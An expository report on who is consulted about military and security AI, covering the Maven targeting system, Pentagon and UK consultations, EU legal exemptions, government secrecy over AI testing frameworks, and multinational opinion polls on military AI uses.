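# Who is consulted on military and security AI, and who is left out

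## What counts as consulting a public about military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, manage supplies, recommend targets and guide weapons. Security agencies use much of the same technology to watch borders and people. Governments, United Nations bodies, pollsters and AI companies gather opinions on what limits these uses should have through written consultations, surveys, citizens' assemblies, treaty negotiations, summits, and exercises in which a company asks people what rules its models should follow. These methods differ in who can take part and how much weight their answers carry.

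The Maven Smart System, the United States military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, gives an idea of how many people have a stake. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how an operator uses the system, which is built by the data company Palantir. Computer-vision models scan live video from satellites and drones and put a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. The operator selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The operator compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program.

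On that account, the software ranks ways to strike, and a person picks the target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials described a larger role, in which the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets as well as to help choose the weapons in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

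### The people a targeting system touches

American citizens pay for Maven, and their government uses it. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion platform. Citizens may also appear in the system's data, because it is spreading to services that operate within the United States. *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials are extending it to the National Guard Bureau and that the Coast Guard, which enforces the law at sea as well as defending the coast, is also pursuing it.

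Soldiers are the users of military AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an army corps used a team of 20 to match targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The smaller team has no less legal responsibility. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has told the United Nations that the humans who use a system must comply with the law of war, since the system itself cannot. Training has had to catch up with the software. "Maven's use is being fielded so fast," said Mike Clowser, who leads the U.S. Army centre's training plan for it. A week-long course for trainers ended on 27 February 2026, the day before the strikes on Iran began.

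NATO members use Maven, and one of its features uses a language model to help staff decide which intelligence they may release to partner countries. An allied officer can therefore act on detections from models that another country chose and tested.

The engineers who build such systems also have a stake in what their work does, and must decide whether they are willing to do it. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the platform. It withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, although nobody had set up a consultation for them.

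Another group is the people who live where the system is used. This group includes enemy soldiers as well as civilians, because the law of war protects soldiers once they are wounded or surrender. On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation has found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish what part, if any, software played.

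The people whose data trained the models are the last group and the hardest to identify. Developers often train computer-vision systems on images chosen for a specific task. They train large language models, which interpret and produce text, on web pages, books, code and much else, so almost anyone who has written in public may have contributed a little. Other people's data enters while the system is running. At US Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warns about militaries reusing data collected for civilian purposes.

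The groups overlap. A student in Iran who keeps a blog may have helped to train a language model and may also live under the drones that feed Maven. Any group whose lives or rights a system may alter is an affected public, whether or not it lives under the state that uses the system. (Some political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which they call the all-affected principle.)

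### Military AI, security AI and the rules inside a model

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, from logistics and intelligence analysis to target selection and weapons. It includes Maven as well as programs that predict when a truck engine will fail. Human Rights Watch groups the uses related to force into four categories: autonomy, where AI pilots an aircraft or picks a target; insight, where it infers from data, for example, that a certain person is a fighter; decision-making, where it recommends a course of action; and management, where it coordinates many units, such as a swarm of drones.

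Security AI is AI used for intelligence, surveillance, border control and policing in the name of national security. One example is the European Union's Roborder project, a border-protection tool meant to operate drones in swarms. Human Rights Watch lists Roborder among military applications, and the Coast Guard has shown interest in Maven, which suggests that the same product can move easily between military and security use. But the law differs between the two, and in policing, human rights law permits force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), warns that if states develop autonomous weapons for use against people, law enforcement may end up using them too, which would probably be incompatible with that standard.

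An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is Israel's Harpy, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and have argued for years over exactly how to define them. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's drafting body, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally characterised them as combinations of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

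In September 2026 the chair of that body explained on the record how to read the wording as it then stood. What counts is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function, so a manufacturer could not take a weapon outside the definition by describing it as something else. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also said that if the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, that is a specific group of targets. If they name only a class of target and the machine works out which objects to hit, the weapon stays within the definition.

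A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides. Examples include Maven and Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. The magazine +972 reported that Lavender generated tens of thousands of names of people suspected of links to Palestinian armed groups, and that officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often checking only that the target was male. A human formally made every decision, but Human Rights Watch worries that at this pace the decision becomes automatic in practice. The ICRC accepts that decision-support systems may help reduce civilian harm if they support human decisions rather than replace them.

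The boundary between the two categories limits what a consultation covers. Diplomats' mandate to discuss autonomous weapons does not extend to Maven. Similarly, a government that surveys people about weapons that choose their own targets will not learn what they think of software that proposes targets to an officer.

An alignment target is the set of values, rules or instructions that a developer trains an AI system to follow. For example, a company might train a language model to refuse help with building a bomb, or to give even-handed answers on contested political questions. The alignment target shapes how the model responds to any customer's requests, whereas a contract governs what a particular customer may do with the model. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was about permitted use. Anthropic's language model, Claude, supplied Maven's language functions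 under terms of service that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those terms and allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic has challenged in court.

### Informing, consulting and sharing a decision

People use the word "consultation" loosely, for at least three different things.

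A government informs people when it tells them what it is doing or plans to do, as the Pentagon did when it released video demonstrations of Maven. In November 2026, after President Trump ordered a new name for the Pentagon's AI office, which oversees Maven, experts urged the department to tell the public more about the office, as it used to do (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The public only receives this kind of information, but it still matters for consultation because people can hardly have a view on a system they have never heard of.

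Consulting means asking for views while keeping the decision. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair of the Geneva talks held informal consultations on the draft text in early 2026, where observers could comment. An observer is an organisation, or a state outside the treaty, that may attend but has no part in decisions. A consulted party can propose specific wording, as the ICRC's working paper of August 2026 did when it drafted a new numbered paragraph to ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence. The treaty's member states could take up the paragraph or ignore it.

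A participant shares in a decision when its agreement or vote counts towards the outcome. In Geneva the member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Turkey's delegate used that position in September 2026, saying that Turkey was ready to join on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and that certain qualifying phrases were "essential for us to join consensus". The ICRC had made a request, but Turkey, as a member state, could set a condition. Within days the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

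An organiser's name for an exercise does not determine which of these it is. A ministry that invites comments on a contract it has already signed is informing people, even if it calls the exercise a consultation.

### Speaking for oneself and speaking through others

The Google employees who protested in 2018 spoke for themselves, as do residents who answer an open call for comments and survivors who testify about an air strike. But most people's views on military AI come through intermediaries of several kinds.

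A government speaks for its state. Turkey's delegate spoke with the authority of the office and did not need to show what Turks think about autonomous weapons. A government can claim to represent only its own population, and that claim is little evidence of the views of those in it who disagree with the government or fear it.

An advocacy group speaks for a cause, and often for people who never appointed it. Human Rights Watch draws on its research to argue on behalf of civilians in war, and it helped found Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations. Civilians in Gaza or Iran did not elect these groups and cannot vote them out. They may still recognise their own interests in what the groups say, and in some places nobody else may be arguing for them.

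A statistical sample represents people by resembling them. A pollster who questions 1,000 adults chosen at random can estimate how all adults would have answered, although none of the 1,000 speaks for anyone else. The method works less well for small groups. If 1 percent of a country's adults live near a contested border, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them, and an estimate from ten people has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points. The pollster would have to sample that group separately to learn much about it.

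### Four questions to ask of any route

Four questions bring out the differences between one way of gathering views and another.

1. Who is eligible? A call for comments may be open to anyone with an internet connection, or only to citizens, or only to companies and institutes that the organiser recognises. A family in Minab would fall outside most definitions of the American public.
2. Who selects? Eligibility only creates a pool. Volunteers select themselves, a pollster or a lottery draws names, a foreign ministry appoints its delegate, and a company may invite whichever of its users it likes.
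3. What is asked? "Should the army use Maven?" and "How long should an officer spend checking each target?" are both questions about the same software, but the second takes its use for granted.
4. What can the answer change? It might alter a law, a budget, a sentence in a draft treaty or the training of a model. It might also go into a summary that no official has any duty to read.

The routes feed into one another. A government may use a public consultation or a poll to set its national position, which its diplomats then take into treaty talks, where campaigners may cite the same poll to them. Citizens' assemblies take longer and involve fewer people than polls, and usually address their recommendations to the government or institution that convened them. Summits outside the United Nations let states try out wording on the wider military uses of AI, including decision support, and states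 can later bring some of that wording back to the UN. Company exercises are largely separate from this process. The answers go to the developer and may influence an alignment target, and the resulting model may then be used in a military system under a contract. People in conflict zones can in principle take part in any of these routes in person, or be represented by a government, an advocate or a survey sample.

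## How governments consult their own citizens, and where secrecy stops it

In July 2018, just after Google decided to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for its use of AI. That October, Inside Defense's *Pentagon tech advisers plan public listening tour* reported that employees at several technology companies still opposed working on AI for the military. The board planned to hear from the public as well as experts, and it wanted to help rebuild the Pentagon's ties with universities and the private sector.

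### The Pentagon's AI principles

The board scheduled three closed meetings with invited experts, each paired with a session where any member of the public could speak. The first public session did not take place because a government shutdown in January 2019 had closed the office that publishes notices of federal meetings, and the board could not lawfully meet in public without giving notice. Only the experts met, at Harvard. Public sessions went ahead at Carnegie Mellon University in March and at Stanford in April. About two dozen people spoke at Stanford, for up to five minutes each, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics*. They included campaigners against autonomous weapons, professors, defence contractors and veterans.

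An appendix to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* lists 38 people who attended the closed meetings, and a few others asked the board to withhold their names. Of the 38, twenty-one worked at universities, nine at companies or AI laboratories, five at think tanks or research institutes, and three for humanitarian or arms-control organisations. One was Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, who now runs Anthropic, which is in dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses of its AI. None of the 38 worked for an institution in a country where American troops were fighting.

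People could also comment online, and some foreigners did so. The Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019) contains 17 submissions, nine of them from people in business, including employees of Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton. The board had already heard from several of the commenters. The ICRC, the Arms Control Association and the philosopher Seth Lazar had all been represented in the expert meetings, and the board had interviewed a fourth commenter separately. One of the few who seem to have come from outside that circle, the consultant Monique Kuykendoll Quarterman, objected that the board appeared to have no Black or Hispanic members.

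The Pentagon's own staff had more access than any of these people. Representatives of about 25 defence organisations met monthly to help the board, and more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" the draft principles. The board used their comments to refine its recommendations. In its account of the process, the board mentions no comparable session in which the public could question a draft.

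In October 2019 the board recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" meant that people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain answerable for outcomes. "Governable" meant that a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and that a person or an automatic mechanism should be able to shut it down if it behaved in unintended ways. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles in February 2020, but his wording of "governable" left out the board's reference to escalation.

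The public's influence on this result is hard to find. The phrase about appropriate judgment closely follows a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association had asked for weapons that disarm themselves when they lose contact with their operators, and for a rule that AI would never make decisions about nuclear launches. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh had urged the United States to support limits on fully autonomous weapons similar to the limits on chemical weapons. The principles contain none of these limits, but they did give critics and officials a public standard to cite. The Defense Innovation Board also followed up on its advice. Its *Public Meeting Minutes* (2020) record an update on how the Pentagon was carrying out past recommendations, as well as 15 public commenters.

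The Pentagon has since folded the board into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board. It is less clear whether the principles still apply. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the January 2026 strategy omits them but does not explicitly rescind the department's older preference for meaningful human control.

### A commission that met in private

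While the Defense Innovation Board was holding its listening sessions, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was advising on much of the same subject in closed meetings. Congress had created the 15-member commission in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired both the commission and the board.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sued in September 2019. EPIC (2019) complained that the commission had failed to open its meetings, announce them in advance or make its documents available. The case involved two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records that an agency already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisers to give notice of meetings, hold them in public and publish their papers without waiting for a request.

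EPIC won under both laws. The court ruled in December 2019 that the commission was an agency subject to the first law. The government then argued that the commission could not also be subject to the second, the advisory-committee law. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in June 2020 in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020). Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) explained that the advisory-committee law applied because the members were not federal employees.

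The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020. By then it had also given EPIC thousands of pages of records, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). In March 2021 the commission delivered its final report, which advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons. It settled the rest of the case with EPIC that July and closed in October.

The lawsuit gave the public a right to watch the commission's meetings, which in the previous section's terms is informing more than consulting. That right also came late, about eight months before the final report. Still, the commission finished its work on a sensitive subject under open-meeting rules, which is evidence that such advice doesn't have to be given in private.

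### The House of Lords inquiry

The United Kingdom consulted its citizens through Parliament. In January 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up a cross-party committee on AI in weapon systems. The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, was among those who submitted evidence. Parliamentary committees choose their witnesses but accept written evidence from anyone, so critics who weren't invited could still put their arguments on the record. The committee's members were a narrower group, and Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) describes them as coming entirely from the core of Britain's political and security establishment.

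In its December 2023 report, the committee found that the Ministry of Defence had not kept its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" with AI and had not been as transparent as it claimed. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee called on the government to "seek, establish and retain public confidence and democratic endorsement", partly by giving Parliament a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons.

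The government replied in February 2024 to the report's 36 conclusions and recommendations. It agreed that it should proceed with caution and said it was already doing so. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* said the reply merely confirmed a course that ministers had already chosen.

The committee wanted the government to adopt official definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, so that Parliament could tell which systems a policy covered. The ministry had argued in evidence that a narrow definition could quickly become outdated and get in the way of international talks. The committee answered in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* that other states had managed to write flexible definitions, but the government declined to adopt one.

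The Lords debated the government's reply in April 2024, and the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, restated the government's position. The committee existed only for this inquiry. The government gave it a formal, point-by-point answer, but the people who submitted comments to the Defense Innovation Board never received one.

### Eight thousand submissions to the Strategic Defence Review

Britain's next consultation reached more people but had less to do with AI. In 2024 the new Labour government appointed three outside reviewers to reconsider all of defence policy: the former NATO secretary-general George Robertson, the retired general Richard Barrons and the foreign-policy expert Fiona Hill. They published about 35 propositions and invited responses until 30 September. According to UK Defence Journal's *Government asks public for views on new defence review*, each respondent could make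 one submission through a single online portal, with up to 500 words on each proposition.

The reviewers told the UK Parliament that they had received 14,500 expressions of interest and about 8,000 submissions. In a ministerial answer, *Strategic Defence Review*, Carns (2025) put the number of individuals who responded at 1,700, an average of nearly five submissions each.

It is also unclear how many of the 1,700 respondents were ordinary members of the public. Alistair Carns, the veterans minister, said that a separate internal survey of serving personnel had drawn 800 responses. When an MP asked what share of the 1,700 were serving or former members of the forces, Pollard (2025), in *Strategic Defence Review*, said the ministry could not give an exact proportion, but that about 800 responses had come from the ministry, the forces and veterans during the call for evidence. The two ministers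 may have been describing the same 800 responses. If the 800 were people counted among the 1,700, nearly half the respondents had ties to defence, but if they were individual answers, they made up a tenth of the 8,000 received.

The reviewers used AI to go through the submissions. One of them told the UK Parliament that they would still be reading without it, and said the review combined a distillation of the evidence with the reviewers' own interpretation. Respondents therefore influenced the result only indirectly, since software sorted their submissions and three people then interpreted them. The reviewers and the ministry also set up citizens' panels, and Hill told the UK Parliament that public outreach could have begun a little earlier.

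The government published the review in June 2025 and accepted all of its recommendations. One was a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, that would use AI to help connect sensors with weapons. The consultation figures do not show how many of the 1,700 people mentioned targeting software or wanted more of it.

### Laws that exempt defence and national security

European lawmakers have written broad rules for AI, but both main texts exclude military uses. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The Commission's original proposal exempted only military uses, and national governments added defence and national security during negotiations. They argued that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The Act's preamble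 adds that international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force.

Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies when a police force uses a surveillance system built for an army. Whether it covers a border drone may therefore depend on who flies the drone and why. The Act also requires developers to register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but the entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot read.

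The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

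The drafting was also partly closed. Civil society groups attended the full negotiating committee as observers, but from early 2023 the states moved the detailed drafting into a group reserved for potential parties to the treaty. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this to avoid revealing its negotiating positions to outsiders. Observers could still comment on drafts in the full committee, but only after governments had done much of the bargaining. Under one article of the finished convention, parties are meant to seek public discussion of important questions about AI.

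These exemptions still allow a government to consult people about military AI, but they remove the occasions when it would have to. A company selling a hiring tool in Europe has documentation duties and must deal with a regulator who can ask questions and take complaints from citizens. Neither text gives someone who objects to targeting software an equivalent place to complain.

### How open Washington is in 2026

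The current American strategy went through no public process like the one in 2018. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum calls for feedback within days from the military operators who use AI, but does not mention public comment. Some initiatives are in a classified annex.

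The new memorandum is public, so people can read what the department intends. It includes a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set in statute. The five ethics principles that came out of the 2018 consultation are department policy, not statute, and Hegseth also ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum. He or a future secretary could set the principles aside without consulting anyone.

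Rules for testing the most advanced models are even less visible. These models are mostly commercial products, but security agencies help run the tests, and the Pentagon buys from the same companies. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The letter also raised reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing unit to stop publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, the instruction was to pause public reports while the order took effect.

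On 4 August officials gave executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI a preview of a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the meetings, who said the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Officials planned a public event to promote the framework but said they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Firms that had not attended the meetings worried that they could not judge whether to volunteer without seeing the framework.

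The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text of the US government's secret AI evaluation framework and then sued. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, set out the group's argument that the executive branch was deciding, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products. Free-market groups also objected. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that a private framework violates the rule of law. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as revealing very little.

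Later that month the two sides agreed on a narrower list of key documents. The government then declined to produce them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of these records. The framework is seven pages long, and most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could get early access to a model.

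### When secrecy is justified

Governments have real reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of the data sources that feed Maven would show an adversary which of its communications and movements the United States can see. If an army knew which vehicles a computer-vision model tends to miss, it could disguise its missile launchers as those vehicles. Detailed results from a hacking test might help someone repeat the attack. The October letter makes a similar claim, warning of "grave damage to national security".

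Speed is a separate argument against consultation. The Defense Innovation Board took 15 months from assignment to recommendations, and Esper took about four more to adopt them. Maven's user base doubled in eight months of 2026. A consultation on the board's schedule could easily end up describing software the military has already replaced.

The usual reply is that people can debate principles and limits without learning anything about operations. They don't need to know a satellite's position or a model's error rate to debate whether software may nominate a person, as opposed to a vehicle, for attack, or whether a human must approve each strike. The board's work supports this, because it consulted serving commanders on its draft in private and still published its principles, its reasoning and most of its experts' names. Debating principles early also answers much of the argument from speed,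 because a limit on what software may do to people can outlast several generations of the software.

The reply is weaker for precise rules. Armed forces often classify their rules of engagement because an enemy who knows them can exploit them, and an enemy might also exploit a published minimum time for checking each target. But a principle such as "appropriate levels of judgment" is hard to assess without such a figure. Legislators with security clearance could examine the figure in private, and a ministry could release totals and error rates after a campaign. Either would be a compromise, since the public would be trusting someone else's reading of the evidence.

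The strongest version of the secrecy argument does not fit the American framework well. The government can keep a benchmark classified and still publish who must take it, who sees the results and what happens after a failure. Its own index separates some of these things. There, the government cites national security for the framework and the partner lists. It identifies only one record, a draft executive order, as covering the legal authority behind the scheme, and for that record it relies solely on the exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

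## Opinion polls: which countries are asked and what the answers show

Polls can reach people who would never answer a government's call for comments, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. Pollsters can also survey the public when a ministry would rather not consult anyone. Campaigners on military AI have put polls to a more unusual use, citing them as evidence of what international law requires.

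### Polls as evidence of the public conscience

The legal argument rests on the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed the first version in 1899. Human Rights Watch (2018) quotes the version in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which international law protects civilians and combatants through custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even when no treaty covers a case.

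No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners argue that the clause applies to them. Human Rights Watch says that public and government opinion can show what the public conscience dictates, and cites several surveys in which most respondents opposed the weapons.

Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can do. On a narrow reading, it is a reminder that a gap in the treaties is not permission and that customary law still binds states. On a broad reading, the public conscience can itself make a weapon unlawful. According to a blog essay from the ICRC (2017), many people reject the broad reading because the public conscience is so hard to determine. The essay accepts that most respondents find autonomous weapons deeply disturbing, but if majority opinion counts, somebody has to decide which public the majority must come from.

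Opponents of a ban also argue that the public is too fickle, divided and easily manipulated for its opinion to serve as law, according to Good Authority, a political science website. A related problem is that conscience involves a sense of duty, and someone can tell a pollster that a weapon sounds alarming without thinking that anyone has a duty to give it up.

The best-known polls on autonomous weapons are now mainly of historical interest. In 2018 the polling company Ipsos questioned 18,795 people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61 percent opposed using these weapons in war and 22 percent supported it. In India 50 percent were in favor and 37 percent against, while in Israel opinion was evenly split, with 41 percent on each side. The campaign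 used the results to press for a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2019) quoted the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, as saying that the public increasingly expected governments to take strong action.

Ipsos told respondents that, unlike the drones of the time, the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, and then asked how they felt about their use in war. It didn't specify an enemy, a purpose or an alternative. The 61 percent figure is therefore reasonable evidence of how people in 2018 reacted to the general idea, but not of how they would have judged a particular system in a particular war.

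An even earlier poll, conducted in 2015 by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, had a weaker sample. It collected answers in 14 languages from just over 1,000 people in 54 countries. Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015) acknowledged, despite its headline, that the sample was not representative.

### Nine countries in early 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed recent evidence, from a survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries that covers much more than autonomous weapons. The researchers preregistered the survey, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Ipsos ran it online from 28 January to 2 March 2026, finishing two days after the United States began its campaign against Iran.

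Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three were non-lethal: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes during combat, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involved lethal force: identifying potential targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and, in a defence system, detecting and destroying enemy units "without human intervention". In each set, the machine's authority increases from the first use to the third.

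The table shows each country's average rating, from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The last column shows average agreement, also out of 7, with a separate statement that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| | Supply routes | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Destroys units unaided | Machines should never decide |
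|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
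| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses as a group to the lethal ones, and they liked the fully autonomous weapon least. But only in the United Kingdom did that weapon's average fall below 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but a scale from 1 to 7 has its midpoint at 4.)

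All nine samples gave a rating above 4 to AI that identifies targets for air strikes, which is close to what Maven does. Polls that ask only about killer robots do not measure opinion on this use. The question's wording also favored the software, because it left out how often the system makes mistakes and how long an officer spends checking each target. People who accept AI that identifies potential targets would not necessarily accept the 20-second checks reported for Lavender.

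The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Spanish respondents agreed strongly, at 6.09, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Yet they also gave 4.87, well above the midpoint, to a machine that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The same pattern appeared in seven of the other eight countries. The most likely explanation is the wording, since the general statement mentions life and death, while the example describes a defence system, enemy units and a battlefield, and mentions no civilians. Campaigners and defence ministries could therefore cite the same survey to support opposing positions.

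Jungherr and colleagues then looked at what predicts a person's overall support for the six uses. The strongest predictor was the belief that AI benefits society. With other factors held constant, people who scored one point higher on that belief scored 0.45 points higher on support. Hawkishness, or readiness to accept military force, came second at 0.17 points. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no relationship with overall support, although people who were more opposed tended to rate the fully autonomous weapon lower. About 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, so two people in the same country typically differed far more than two national averages did.

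People who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of military AI, by 0.10 points, which surprised the researchers. These people may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own country must have it, or they may see AI as powerful in both good and bad ways. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

These findings pose a problem for the argument from public conscience. If people judge military AI mostly by how useful they find AI in general, their answers about weapons could change just because their opinion of chatbots did.

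In France, 28.5 percent of respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. Women, older people and people with less education were more likely to do this, as were people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy. The averages in the table exclude them, so they probably overstate support slightly. The answers from China need extra caution because respondents there may hesitate to criticise the armed forces. Each country's sample covered only adults who use the internet.

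### Taiwan compared with Finland

Taiwan is the one place in the survey where many analysts think a major war could break out. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwanese respondents gave the fully autonomous weapon its highest rating, 5.06, but with about 900 answers from each side, this is too close to China's 4.98 to tell them apart. Chinese respondents rated every other use higher than Taiwanese respondents did. Ratings also fell least in Taiwan, by 0.22 points, between software that suggests attacks and a system that carries them out alone. In Germany they fell by 0.65.

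Respondents in Taiwan agreed more strongly than those in any other sample, at 5.48 out of 7, that the use of military force is never justified. They may have taken the question about a defence system to be about repelling an invasion.

Fear of a powerful neighbour cannot fully explain Taiwan's high support, because Finland has a long border with Russia and its respondents gave the same weapon 4.22, the third-lowest rating. The two publics differ more in their views of AI. Belief in AI's benefits was second-highest of the nine countries in Taiwan and lowest in Finland. Such comparisons are rough because, as Jungherr and colleagues caution, people in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently. Still, they suggest that Taiwan's support owes at least as much to optimism about technology as to the threat of war.

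### How context changes the answer

A decade ago, American researchers were arguing about how firmly the public opposed killer robots. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans to test whether they were as hostile to the weapons as Human Rights Watch claimed. She recalled in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that a majority opposed them, including a majority of military personnel, and that people who were unsure leaned towards caution.

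Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how far that opposition went. Support was higher among respondents asked about weapons that worked better than the alternatives or would protect American troops. Carpenter objected that this was the wrong way to measure conscience. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had wanted to give the opposition a hard test. If people had still objected when the weapons saved their own soldiers, that would have been strong evidence of moral conviction. He also suspected that opposition would grow if respondents learned that the weapons performed worse than others, but left that for future research.

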